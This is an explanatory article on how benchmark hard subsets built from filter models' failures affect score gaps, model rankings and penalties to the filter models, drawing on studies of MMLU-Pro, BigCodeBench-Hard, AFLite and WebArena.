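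The results on a smaller set of 111 questions from computer science papers are less orderly. The percentages published for o3 correspond to whole numbers of correct answers, which total 49 and match the model's reported pooled score of 44.1%. For DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports the easy and hard results, and the medium result can be calculated from the model's pooled score of 31.5%.

| Level | Questions | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
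|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 14 (100%) | 10 (71.4%) |
| Medium | 20 | 12 (60%) | 15 (75%) |
| Hard | 77 | 9 (11.7%) | 24 (31.2%) |

DeepSeek-R1's score drops steeply with each step up in difficulty, but o3 scores slightly higher on the medium questions than on the easy ones. The paper attributes this to the small number of questions. That explanation is plausible, because one more correct answer among the 14 easy questions would have raised o3's easy score to 78.6%, above its medium score.

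The difference on the hard questions is more reliable. o3 solved 15 more of them than DeepSeek-R1, which exceeds its lead of 14 on the full set. With the easy and medium questions combined, the gap is 42 points for o3 and 65 for DeepSeek-R1, and the gap formula gives r values of about 0.39 and 0.64. The failures of the four older models were therefore a much better guide to DeepSeek-R1's failures than to o3's, although they predicted both better than Qwen 2.5 Omni's failures predicted those of any model in the time-series test.

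Several features of *RealMath* could explain the larger gaps. A question that four different models fail is less likely to reflect one model's bad luck or particular weakness. Requiring exact answers removes most lucky guesses, which make easy and hard questions more difficult to tell apart. Questions drawn from research papers may also vary more in difficulty than the time-series questions, which are generated from templates. The available results don't show how much each feature contributes.

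### When every model must agree

Splits based on a panel of models can also be so strict that very few questions count as easy. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) graded 381 tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites on which AI agents carry out a user's instructions. They ran the same agent program with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B and three OpenAI models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini). Each of the five models attempted each task five times, for a total of 25 attempts per task.

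A task counted as easy only if all 25 attempts succeeded and as hard only if all 25 failed. Only 14 tasks (4%) were easy, while 158 (41%) were hard and the other 209 fell in between. One failure was enough to keep a task out of the easy class, so a task with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would count as easy only 47% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent.

The size of each class also depends on which models are on the panel. Under a rule this strict, adding a model can shrink the easy and hard classes but can't enlarge them. A weak model keeps tasks out of the easy class, while a strong one keeps tasks out of the hard class. The share of tasks classed as easy, 4%, therefore depends more on these five models and the number of attempts they had than on the websites.

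Zambrano and colleagues used the hard tasks to study planning. One model wrote a plan, then the same model or another carried out the task. The models were GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three had been on the original panel, so the experiment tests whether the tasks stay hard for the same models when planning is added, but does not measure the gap for outside models. With planning, the models solved 45 of the 158 tasks (28%) at least once.

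The researchers attribute every such success to planning, because the agent without planning had failed all 25 times. But they tried 39 combinations of models and planning methods, with five attempts each, so every task got 195 new attempts. Suppose planning had no effect and an agent had a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It would fail all of the first 25 attempts 78% of the time, and would succeed at least once in the next 195 about 86% of the time. So some of the 45 tasks may have needed only more attempts rather than planning.

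The best combination, with GPT-4.1-mini as planner and Gemini 2.5 Flash as executor, solved 10.7% of the hard tasks at least once in five attempts. The researchers did not give the original agent another five attempts at the same tasks, so the experiment shows that some tasks labeled hard could be solved, but not how much of that was due to planning.

### Why gaps shrink at both ends

The gap formula implies that gaps shrink as a model's accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. When models can guess, the lower limit is the accuracy expected from guessing instead of 0%, because guessing gives about the same accuracy on easy and hard questions with the same number of options.

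The effect of guessing is easy to calculate. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance c of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)c.

Subtracting its accuracy on the hard questions from its accuracy on the easy ones gives

gap = (1 − c)(k_easy − k_hard).

Guessing reduces a 40-point difference in what a model knows to an accuracy gap of 30 points on four-option questions and 20 points on two-option questions. The filter model's lucky guesses shrink the gap further by putting some questions it didn't know the answer to in the easy subset.

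The invented pool from the previous section, with difficulties of −1.6 and 1.6, shows both effects together. The filter model again has an ability of 0. In the table below, a model's chance of solving a question without guessing follows the Rasch model, and the filter model and the outside model both guess when they can't solve it. Each cell gives the outside model's gap in points, with its pooled score in brackets.

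| Outside model's ability | Exact answer required | Four options | Two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 5 (4%) | 3 (28%) | 2 (52%) |
| −2 | 25 (21%) | 15 (41%) | 8 (61%) |
| 0 | 44 (50%) | 26 (63%) | 15 (75%) |
| 2 | 25 (79%) | 15 (84%) | 8 (89%) |
| 4 | 5 (96%) | 3 (97%) | 2 (98%) |

The questions are equally difficult in every cell, yet the gap ranges from 2 to 44 points. In each column, the gap is largest for a model as able as the filter model and smaller for weaker and stronger ones. Switching from exact answers to two-option multiple choice cuts the gap by about two thirds.

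The time-series results fit the upper half of this table. Across the five models, the gap never shrinks as the estimated pooled score rises from 52% to 67%, and it ranges from 5 to 29 points. Llama-3.2 and SmolVLM may therefore have small gaps because they were guessing on most questions, including easy ones, rather than because they could answer many questions and did no worse on the ones Qwen 2.5 Omni failed. Five models are too few to settle this, particularly when the mix of two-option and four-option questions is unknown.

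A strong model may fail too few tasks to show a large gap. The best system on SWE-Bench Pro V2 fails only four. Even if all four were among the 51 hard tasks, it would still solve 92% of those, so its gap could be at most 8 points, compared with about 37 for Claude Haiku 5.5. The difference between the two systems is therefore no reason to doubt that the 51 tasks are harder.

A hard set made from the failures of older models therefore tends to become less useful as models improve. BIG-Bench Hard is a well-known example, although its builders selected whole tasks instead of single questions. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) chose 23 tasks on which earlier models had not beaten the average human rater. They then asked models to reason step by step before answering, and Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the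 23. Much of the difficulty depended on how earlier evaluators had prompted their models.

Within three years the leading models had nearly perfect scores on many of the tasks. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) responded with *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, which replaces each of the 23 tasks with a harder one that tests similar skills. The best general-purpose model they tried averaged 9.8% on the new tasks, and the best model specialised in reasoning averaged 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which give the most weight to the tasks with the lowest scores, so they are lower than ordinary averages would be. The new tasks make differences between models visible again, but scores on them can't be compared directly with scores on the old ones.

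## Do models keep their order on the hard subset?

Models that score well above chance on a hard subset usually keep roughly the order they had on the full pool. The order becomes unreliable for models scoring near chance, and models related to the filter model can fall behind models they beat elsewhere. The main evidence is a 2021 experiment with 18 filter models and a 2026 analysis of MMLU-Pro and BigCodeBench-Hard.

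### How two models can swap places

A gap compares a model with itself, so two models can both have large gaps and still change places. If the split labels a share p of the pool easy, a model's accuracy on the hard subset is

H = q − p × gap,

where q is its pooled score. The model with the higher pooled score falls behind on the hard subset if its gap is sufficiently larger than the other model's. This happens when p times the difference between the gaps exceeds its lead on the pool.

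Suppose the filter model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and two other models score as follows.

| Model | 600 easy questions | 400 hard questions | Pooled score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 540 (90%) | 160 (40%) | 70% | 50 |
| Y | 468 (78%) | 192 (48%) | 66% | 30 |

Both models score much lower on the hard questions, but X goes from leading Y by 4 points on the pool to trailing it by 8 on the hard subset. X's failures correlate more strongly with the filter model's (r = 0.53) than Y's do (r = 0.31).

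Under the Rasch model, two models' expected scores keep the same order on any subset of questions. If the models swap places on the hard subset, either some questions favour one model over the other or chance has reversed a small difference. Chance reverses many small differences. When Zheng and Yang drew random subsets with half of a benchmark's questions, typically 11% to 35% of near-tied pairs from different model lines swapped places, depending on the benchmark. A count of swaps on a hard subset therefore means little without the same count for random subsets of equal size.

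### The AFLite algorithm

The 2021 experiment used AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering. *WinoGrande* (2019), a test of commonsense reasoning, introduced the algorithm to remove examples that a model can answer from accidental patterns in the data, such as a word that appears mostly with one answer. AFLite does not use the filter model's own answers. It removes an example if very simple classifiers can predict the answer from the filter model's internal representation of it. The steps are:

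1. Train the filter model briefly on a small part of the dataset, then discard that part. *WinoGrande* used 6,000 of its 53,000 examples.
2. Use the filter model to turn each remaining example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Choose a random set of examples, train a linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and have it predict the answers to the rest. Repeat this with many random sets, for example 64.
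4. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were right. Only predictions from classifiers that did not train on the example count.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number per round, provided that their scores reach a threshold such as 75%.
6. Return to step 3 with the remaining examples. Stop when too few of them reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its target size.

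Early results suggested that models would keep their order. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They compared three models under three filters of increasing strength.

| Filter | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
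|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% |
| ESIM+GloVe | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% |
| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% |

Every filter lowered all three models' scores but left their order unchanged. The gap between the weakest and strongest model grew from about 4 points to between 11 and 17. Even the weakest filter lowered RoBERTa's score by almost 14 points.

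However, Le Bras and colleagues filtered the training data as well as the test data, and changing the training data can reorder models by itself. On ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, EfficientNet-B0 trailed ResNet-50 by 2.9 points before filtering and led it by 0.1 points afterwards. But it also led by 0.7 points when both models trained on a random 40% of the images, so a smaller training set was enough to change the order even without filtering.

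### Eighteen models as filters and test subjects

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) avoided this complication by filtering only the evaluation examples. They ran AFLite on the training examples and, in each round, used the same classifiers, trained only on training examples, to find predictable evaluation examples. They removed every evaluation example whose predictability reached the threshold, with no limit per round.

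The researchers used 18 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa. They used each model as a filter and also tested it on the subsets produced by all 18 filters. The four datasets were SNLI, the similar but more varied MNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

The copy of each model used as a filter was trained on only 10% of the examples in MNLI or SNLI, or on 5,000 examples in the other two datasets. A separate copy, trained on the full training set, was used for testing. When a model was tested on its own hard subset, the two copies therefore shared a pretrained base but were trained separately. The results are averages over three training runs for filtering and three for testing.

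In most cases the first round of filtering removed more than half of the evaluation examples. Stronger filters generally lowered scores on all four datasets. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Random guessing among MNLI's three answers gives 33%. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, most models stayed well above chance even with the strongest filters.

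The weakest models were a partial exception, because their scores rose slightly on three of the datasets as the filters became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on rules of thumb. A weak filter keeps the examples that contradict those rules, and other weak models can do worse than chance on them. A stronger filter can answer many of these examples correctly, so it removes them. Replacing a weak filter with a strong one can therefore raise the weakest models' scores and lower the best models' scores, which narrows the gap between them.

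The order of the models depended on which model did the filtering. On MNLI and SNLI, strong filters greatly distorted the order. On the two commonsense tests, models that were strong on the full set still tended to rank higher, although the exact order varied by filter. The order remained inconsistent even when the researchers excluded all cases where the filter and the tested model shared a base.

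The pattern was clearer when the filter model and the tested model shared a base. Almost every model tested this way ranked several places lower on the hard subset than on the full set. The exceptions were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. None ranked higher.

### Biased selection or noise near chance?

Phang and colleagues offer two interpretations of the unstable order. Adversarial filtering may not produce reliable data for comparing models. Alternatively, a strong filter may leave mostly questions that no model can answer, so models perform close to chance and random variation decides their ranks. In that case, we would expect the order to differ between filters even if the filters were not biased against particular models.

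To support the second reading, they point out that all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on the filtered MNLI and SNLI sets, where a few extra correct answers can change a model's rank. But the models were already close together on the full sets. Excluding the weakest model, the other 17 were within 11.5 points of each other on MNLI and 5.9 on SNLI. A narrow range alone therefore doesn't explain why the order was so much less stable on the filtered sets.

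Larger random errors better explain the changes in models' order. For the same number of questions, the standard error of a score is about 1.6 times as large at 40% as at 90%. If the filter also removes three quarters of the questions, the standard error is about 3.3 times as large. The real differences between models also shrink if most of the remaining questions are too hard for all of them. The order was more stable on the two commonsense tests, where scores stayed further above chance, which fits this explanation.

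Models lost places when the filter shared their base, and noise does not explain this. Random changes would push the top models down, because they have little room to rise, but would move models in the middle up about as often as down. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a filter disadvantages models that share its base. For the other models, it can't separate bias from noise, because Phang and colleagues did not compare the filtered sets with random subsets of the same size. The filtered sets also contained more examples on which human annotators disagreed, which could have added to the changes in rank.

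### Questions written to defeat a model

Phang and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on two datasets of questions that people had written so that a model would get them wrong. The question writers saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly and kept trying until it failed. This method produces new hard questions instead of selecting them from an existing pool.

In ANLI, which uses the same task as SNLI, the writers wrote examples to fool BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. Phang and colleagues trained their models on ordinary MNLI and SNLI data and tested them on each round. About half scored at chance on the first round, while the stronger ones did significantly better. On the other two rounds, most scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models scored above it.

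RoBERTa-Large ranked sixth of the 18 models on the full MNLI set, but it scored markedly below chance on the two rounds written against it and fell behind models it had beaten on MNLI.

In AdversarialQA, models must find the answer to a question in a passage. The dataset has separate sets of questions written against the models BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Scores again fell as the targeted model became stronger, but nearly all the models scored above chance, and the stronger ones still did relatively better. Only two of the 18 models were targets in these datasets, and neither was among the strongest, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusions from these results.

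### The order on the questions MMLU-Pro kept

Li made the missing comparison with random subsets, using language models instead of the smaller models of 2021. Li took question-by-question results on the original MMLU from a public leaderboard's archive and matched the text of the questions to those in MMLU-Pro. Of the 13,147 questions in 56 subjects, 6,580 were still in MMLU-Pro. The rest were removed, either because too many of the eight filter models answered them correctly or during a later review.

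Li first compared 75 systems. Five were filter models with archived results, and the other 70 were "clean" systems, which did not descend from any filter model. In 261 of the 2,775 possible pairs (9.4%), the system that scored higher on the full question set scored lower on the kept questions. On random subsets with the same number of questions per subject, only 16 to 39 pairs changed order.

Nearly all of these changes involved systems that did little or no better than random guessing, which gives 25%. The 31 clean systems that scored below 40% on the full question set scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the kept questions. Only 35 of the 75 systems reached 30% on the kept questions. Among their 595 pairs, 7 changed order, which is within the range of 1 to 8 for random subsets. The other 254 changes were among the 2,180 pairs with at least one system below 30%.

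This strongly supports the idea that noise changes the order of models scoring near chance, although Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the first results. It also means the problem affects only some users of the benchmark, since the order can be meaningless for weak systems but reliable for systems that score well above chance on the same questions.

### Matching the difficulty of the kept questions

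Random subsets are easier than the kept questions, so fewer systems score at chance on them. Difficulty alone could therefore cause some of the extra changes in order, and those changes would appear on any equally hard set, whichever models had selected it. In an exploratory analysis, Li drew random subsets that were also matched on difficulty.

Li divided the clean systems into two halves, keeping each model line together, so that no system's own answers would influence the subsets used to compare it. To compare systems in one half, Li measured each question's difficulty as the share of stronger systems in the other half that answered it correctly, using only systems from lines with no filter model. Li then sorted the questions in each subject into eight difficulty levels and drew as many from each level as MMLU-Pro had kept.

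Another version of the comparison also matched the random subsets to the kept questions on the mix of correct letters. Some models prefer a particular letter, so a different mix can change their scores when they guess. The table gives the number of model pairs that changed order on the kept questions and the range this number fell in for 95% of the random subsets.

| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Changed order | Random subsets | Matched on difficulty | Matched on difficulty and letter |
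|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clean systems | 1,191 | 113 | 6–19 | 28–48 | 46–63 |
| Two clean systems above the floor | 241 | 3 | 0–4 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| A filter model and a clean system | 350 | 28 | 0–4 | 0–5 | 0–4 |
| A Llama-2-7b descendant and a clean system | 770 | 315 | 1–9 | 6–18 | 34–44 |

Difficulty and answer letters explain a large part of the changes in order between clean systems, but not all of them. Above the guessing floor, they explain all of the changes. The unexplained excess is largest among descendants of Llama-2-7b, which changed order with clean systems in 41% of pairs.

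Systems with close scores can change order by chance, so Li also counted established reversals, in which one system clearly leads on all the questions and the other clearly leads on the kept ones. Li judged these leads using intervals wide enough to account for testing every pair. The 75 systems showed no established reversals. When Li added 79 systems descended from the filter models, 36 of the 11,781 pairs showed one. In all 36, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose line had four of the eight votes in the original filter.

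The data can't prove that the votes caused these reversals. The later review of MMLU-Pro also removed questions, and its effect can't be separated from that of the filter. The matched subsets were also still up to about two points easier than the kept questions for the stronger clean systems.

### BigCodeBench-Hard

Li compared 153 systems on BigCodeBench-Hard's 148 tasks and on the full set of 1,140, and 935 of the 11,628 pairs of systems (8.0%) changed order. Random sets of 148 tasks changed the order of between 615 and 975 pairs. The hard subset's count is near the top of that range but within it, so choosing hard tasks disturbed the order no more than choosing the same number at random could have.

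The test established no reversals, but this is weak evidence that none exist. With 148 tasks, the standard error of a score of 30% is almost 4 points, and the intervals must be even wider to cover thousands of pairs, so the test could have detected only very large reversals. If a user picks a model because it scores a few points higher on BigCodeBench-Hard, another set of 148 tasks might reverse that difference.

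Li found similar results for two subsets of SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. SWE-bench Lite keeps 300 tasks of limited scope, and SWE-bench Verified keeps 500 that passed a human review. The builders of these subsets did not select tasks by models' failures. Of 276 pairs of systems, 4 changed order on Lite and 2 on Verified, both within the range for random subsets.

### When filtering improves a ranking

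Removing questions can also improve a ranking. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) explains why with Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer is expected to reveal about a model's ability. In the Rasch model, a question's information is P(1 − P), where P is the chance of a right answer, which is highest when P is 50%. If a model can guess, the information is k²(1 − P)/P, where k is the chance that it solves the question without guessing.

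| Chance of solving without guessing | Information, exact answer required | Information, four options |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 0.035 |

Very easy and very hard questions are equally uninformative if they require an exact answer. If they are multiple choice with four options, a very hard question carries about a sixth as much information as a very easy one, because most right answers to it are lucky guesses. Filtering should therefore help when it removes questions that nearly every model answers correctly, and hurt when most of the remaining questions are ones where nearly every model is guessing.

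In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) used seven open models from different developers to filter three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC, MMLU and CommonsenseQA). They counted a question as easy only if all seven models answered it correctly with a confidence above 0.8, and they kept a random tenth of these easy questions. They also removed questions that all seven models could answer from the options alone, which suggests that the questions had appeared in training data. Finally, they thinned out groups of very similar questions.

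The filter removed 69% of ARC, 43% of MMLU and 34% of CommonsenseQA. Gupta and colleagues then measured the Pearson correlation between the scores of 29 models and the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's preferences between models' answers. A correlation of 1 means that the scores and ratings, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line.

| Benchmark | All questions | SMART filtering | Random subset of the same size |
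|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.783 | 0.845 | 0.774 |
| MMLU | 0.764 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.659 |

Agreement improved clearly on ARC and slightly on MMLU, and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. The leading models were closest to the maximum on ARC, with scores above 90%, so it had the most uninformative questions to remove. An older method that filters questions by difficulty and by how sharply they separate models made almost no difference on ARC, with a correlation of 0.784.

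The improvement probably comes more from changes in the distances between models than from changes in their order. Gupta and colleagues compared the order before and after filtering with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.951 for ARC, so only about 10 of the 406 pairs changed places. But Qwen2-72B's lead over Llama-3-8B grew from 5.6 to 10.9 points. Such changes in distance can raise the Pearson correlation even if the order stays the same.

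Removing the questions that all seven filtering models answer correctly can't change the ranking of those seven, because each question adds equally to their totals. It can change the ranking of other models. Qwen-7B-Chat led Gemma-7B by 2.6 points on the full ARC and trailed it by 1.3 on the filtered version, although a difference that small on 1,097 questions could be due to chance.

Selected questions also did better than random ones in two other studies. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) reports that difficult texts found by an automated search reproduce the ranking on the whole set better than randomly chosen texts do, and separate the models more clearly. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) selects questions to match a target spread of difficulty instead of keeping only the hardest. This raised the average rank correlation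 with a reference ranking from 0.890 to 0.930, compared with 0.895 for random subsets.

Wider gaps between scores do not always make a ranking more certain. Li describes a 2026 study in which Liu and colleagues compared the top thirty entries on SWE-bench Verified and found no statistically significant difference between any two neighbours. They then rescored the entries on only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs changed places, but there was still no significant difference within any pair.

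## Is the split unfair to the model that made it and to its relatives?

A filter model loses points on a hard subset when the answers used to select the questions also count towards its score. Li found that in random panels of eight models, this loss averaged 4 points on one benchmark and 6 on another, and that it shrank as the panels grew. Related models outside the panels lost less than a point on average. The falls in rank that Phang and colleagues found and the reversals against Llama-2 descendants on MMLU don't show how many points the models lost, because a drop of one place can mean a fraction of a point or ten points.

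### Where a single vote decides

Suppose a question is labeled hard if fewer than two of four models, A, B, C and D, answer it correctly, and easy otherwise. Whatever A does, the question is hard if B, C and D all fail and easy if at least two of them succeed. A's result matters only when exactly one of the other three succeeds, in which case the question is hard if A fails and easy if A succeeds.

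We can see how the split disadvantages A by using the failures of an outside model, U, to define it instead. In the invented pool of eight questions below, A and U each answer four correctly.

| Question | Right answers among B, C and D | A | U | Hard if A votes | Hard if U votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | ✓ | ✓ | no | no |
| 2 | 2 | – | ✓ | no | no |
| 3 | 1 | ✓ | – | no | yes |
| 4 | 1 | – | ✓ | yes | no |
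| 5 | 1 | ✓ | ✓ | no | no |
| 6 | 1 | – | – | yes | yes |
| 7 | 0 | ✓ | – | yes | yes |
| 8 | 0 | – | – | yes | yes |

When A votes, the hard questions are 4, 6, 7 and 8, and A solves one of them (25%). When U votes, they are 3, 6, 7 and 8, and A solves two (50%). A's own vote lowers its score by 25 points. Only questions 3 and 4 change labels, because they are the only ones where A and U disagree and the other three models are split so that one more vote decides the label. U's own vote also lowers its score by 25 points, from 25% when A votes to 0%.

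Li proves that this works the same way for any panel, threshold and pool. Let h be the number of hard questions when A votes, and a be A's accuracy on them. When U replaces A, x questions leave the hard subset and y questions enter it. A failed all x of the questions that leave, since its failures were what kept them in. It solved all y of the questions that enter, since its successes were what kept them out. If a′ is A's accuracy on the new hard subset, its number of right answers there is

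a′(h − x + y) = ah + y.

Rearranging gives the own-vote penalty:

a′ − a = (x·a′ + y(1 − a′)) / h.

An accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so neither term on the right can be negative. A's own vote can therefore lower its score but never raise it. In the example, x and y are both 1, h is 4 and a′ is 0.5, which gives the penalty of 25 points.

### Fresh answers and related models

The proof depends on A having failed every question that leaves and solved every question that enters. That is certain only for the answers that voted. If A runs again, or if a relative of A takes the test, the formula becomes

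a′ − a = (x(a′ − f) + y(g − a′)) / h,

where all the accuracies now refer to the new answers, f is the accuracy on the questions that leave, and g is the accuracy on those that enter. For the original answers f is 0 and g is 1. For any others, the result can have either sign.

In the example, there are four possible outcomes if A is run again and only its answers to questions 3 and 4 can change. If A again solves question 3 and fails question 4, it scores 25 points lower with its own vote than with U's, as before. If it solves both or neither, it scores the same with either vote. If it fails question 3 and solves question 4, it scores 25 points higher with its own vote.

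Suppose we change a benchmark's hard set from the questions model U failed to the questions model A failed. Models usually repeat many of their failures, so we should expect A's score on the hard set to fall on average. Other models' scores can fall too, whether or not they are related to A. A and U gave opposite results on each question that enters or leaves the set, so a third model agrees with one or the other. If as many questions enter as leave, the third model's score falls when it agrees with A more often than with U on these questions.

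### How the penalty changes with panel size

The algebra gives the direction of the penalty for having a model's own answers count in the vote, but not its size. Li estimated the penalty from archived results, using 100 random panels for each panel size and the thresholds of BigCodeBench-Hard and MMLU-Pro. For each panel member tested, Li replaced either that member or another one with an outside model, and measured the penalty as the difference between the tested member's two scores. The two resulting panels differ by only one model, so the proof still applies.

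| Benchmark | Penalty in panels of 8 | Penalty in the largest panels |
|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 4.07 points | 0.39 points (96 models) |
| MMLU | 6.48 points | 1.03 points (64 models) |

On BigCodeBench, the penalty was almost inversely proportional to panel size. The penalty multiplied by the number of models stayed between 32 and 38 for panels of 4 to 96. We would expect this pattern if the questions' solve rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. In a panel of n models, the other members would then be equally likely to give any number of right answers from 0 to n − 1. Only one of those n counts is at the threshold, so each model's vote would decide about one question in n.

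The penalty fell more slowly on MMLU, where the same product rose from 39 in panels of 4 to 66 in panels of 32 and 64. Relatives on the panel add to the loss. When Li replaced a member together with all its relatives, the extra loss was between 0.25 and 1.26 points on MMLU and between 0.09 and 0.25 on BigCodeBench. Unlike the member's own penalty, this extra loss did not shrink as panels grew, because larger random panels contained more models from the same line. Adding models to a panel is therefore a poor remedy if many of them are related.

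### Answers in another prompt format

BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats. The Complete format gives a detailed description inside the code, and the Instruct format gives a shorter instruction in ordinary language. Li could therefore test 124 models on answers that had not been used to define the split.

Panels of eight models voted with their Complete answers, and Li then scored the members on their Instruct answers. The members lost 1.24 points on the Instruct answers, compared with 4.05 on the Complete answers used for voting. Their 1.24-point loss was 1.22 points larger than the change for ten models that had no vote (95% interval 1.04 to 1.41), so a change in the difficulty of the hard subset doesn't explain it. Across panels of 4 to 64 models, 31% to 34% of the penalty carried over to the other format, whichever format was used for voting.

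If evaluators run a filter model again in the same format to remove the penalty, more than a third of it may remain, because the second run probably repeats more failures than a run in a different format would. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the whole penalty remains.

### Models whose relatives voted

A model can also lose points on a split it did not help define. Li tested this by comparing two kinds of eight-model panel on BigCodeBench. In the concentrated panel, four members came from one model line and the other four from four different lines. The spread panel kept one of the four related models and replaced the other three with models of similar accuracy from lines not yet represented. Li then scored other models from the concentrated line, none of which had been on a panel, and compared them with equally accurate models from lines that had the same number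 of members in both kinds of panel.

The concentrated panel disadvantaged the related models by 0.66 points on average over seven lines (95% interval 0.51 to 0.80). The effect was clear for six of the lines, at 0.33 to 1.00 points. For Mistral it was 0.40 points, which could be chance. Li had decided in advance to call an effect material only if it reached one point, so the average effect counts as detectable but small.

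Spreading the panel seats did not eliminate the disadvantage, because part of it moved to other model lines in smaller amounts. Relatives of the models that gained seats lost between 0.05 and 0.26 points in six of the seven comparisons. The panels voted in one prompt format and Li scored the models in the other, so these results may understate the effect in a benchmark that uses a single format.

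### The filter models of MMLU-Pro

Random panels show what to expect, but benchmark builders don't choose their panels at random. MMLU-Pro is a real case we can examine, because five of its eight filter models have archived results on the original MMLU. These results come from different runs than the ones used to filter the questions, so the penalty could be positive or negative.

Li matched each filter model with systems of similar overall accuracy that did not descend from the panel. The penalty is how much further the filter model falls behind those systems on the questions MMLU-Pro retained than on all the questions. For example, a filter model that trailed by 1 point on all the questions and by 3 points on the retained ones would have a penalty of 2 points.

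The average penalty was 1.68 points (95% interval 1.39 to 1.97). As a check, Li calculated the same average for 53,130 groups of five systems that had not been filters, and none reached 1.68. But the five models differed widely:

| Filter model | Penalty in points |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13b | 5.36 |
| Llama-2-7b | 2.02 |
| Mistral-7B | about 1 |
| Gemma-7B | about 1 |
| Yi-6B | −1.06 |

Llama-2-13b accounts for almost two thirds of the total, and the other four models average about 0.8 points. Half of the panel's votes come from the Llama-2 line, so the scores of models in that line reflect their relatives' votes as well as their own. MMLU-Pro's later review may also have contributed, as it may have to the reversals.

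The evidence is weaker on MMLU-Pro's own versions of the questions, which have up to ten options. The six filter models with results on these versions had an average penalty of 1.57 points (95% interval 0.63 to 2.60). But 687 of 5,005 groups of non-filter systems (14%) had an average penalty at least that large, so a penalty of this size is not unusual among such systems.

### A panel of one

Many hard subsets are made with a single filter model, but the smallest panels in these experiments had four models, so the result for a single model is inferred from the algebra. With no other votes, the filter model's answer alone decides whether each question is included, so the model scores 0% on the hard subset when graded on the answers used to make the split. Its penalty is the score it would have gotten on a hard subset made by another model.

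Suppose the filter model and the scored model each have accuracy p on the pool, and their answers have correlation r. By the gap formula, the scored model's accuracy on the hard subset is then p(1 − r). The table uses p = 60%. The correlation of 0.4 for an unrelated model is at the low end of what Ravikiran and Vohra measured, and the values of 0.8 and 0.6 are invented.

| Answers scored | Correlation with the filter answers | Accuracy on the hard subset |
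|---|---|---|
| The filter model's original answers | 1.0 | 0% |
| A second run of the filter model | 0.8 | 12% |
| A close relative | 0.6 | 24% |
| An unrelated model | 0.4 | 36% |

All four sets of answers have the same pooled score, but the filter model trails the unrelated model by 36 points on its original answers and by 24 on a second run. The filter model's relative trails by 12. Extrapolating the BigCodeBench trend to a panel of one model gives a similar penalty of 32 to 38 points for the original answers. A panel of one therefore likely penalizes its member several times as much as a panel of eight.

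### Two checks by benchmark builders

Few benchmark papers test whether their selection of questions favours or harms particular models. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge about Taiwan, is an exception. It used seven models to choose 1,696 of 2,665 questions, then repeated the selection with six of the models at a time and scored the one left out. Left-out models of middling ability scored within 3 points of the average for the models that made the selection, and the ranking of the left-out models matched their ranking on the full set.

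The builders also tested Qwen3.8-27B, which had no part in selecting the questions. Its score fell by 13.0 points, from 72.0% on the full set to 59.0% on the selected questions. The average for the seven selecting models fell by 15.3 points, from 73.2% to 57.9%. Their extra loss of 2.3 points is consistent with an own-vote penalty, but it could be chance, because a fall of 15.3 points would have put Qwen3.8-27B at 56.7%, just inside its 95% interval of 56.6% to 61.3%. Comparing each selecting model's scores with and without its own vote would measure the penalty directly.

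*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) filters in the opposite direction, favoring requests that models handled correctly. The benchmark tests whether models uphold medical ethics in Japanese when a user pushes for harmful help over several turns. Five models first answered 3,350 harmful requests, and the researchers kept the 1,935 that at least two of them refused, which is the correct response. When exactly one other model refused, a panel member kept the request in by refusing and removed it by complying. A member's own vote therefore can't lower its score on the answers used for filtering, so the bias to check for is one that favors panel members.

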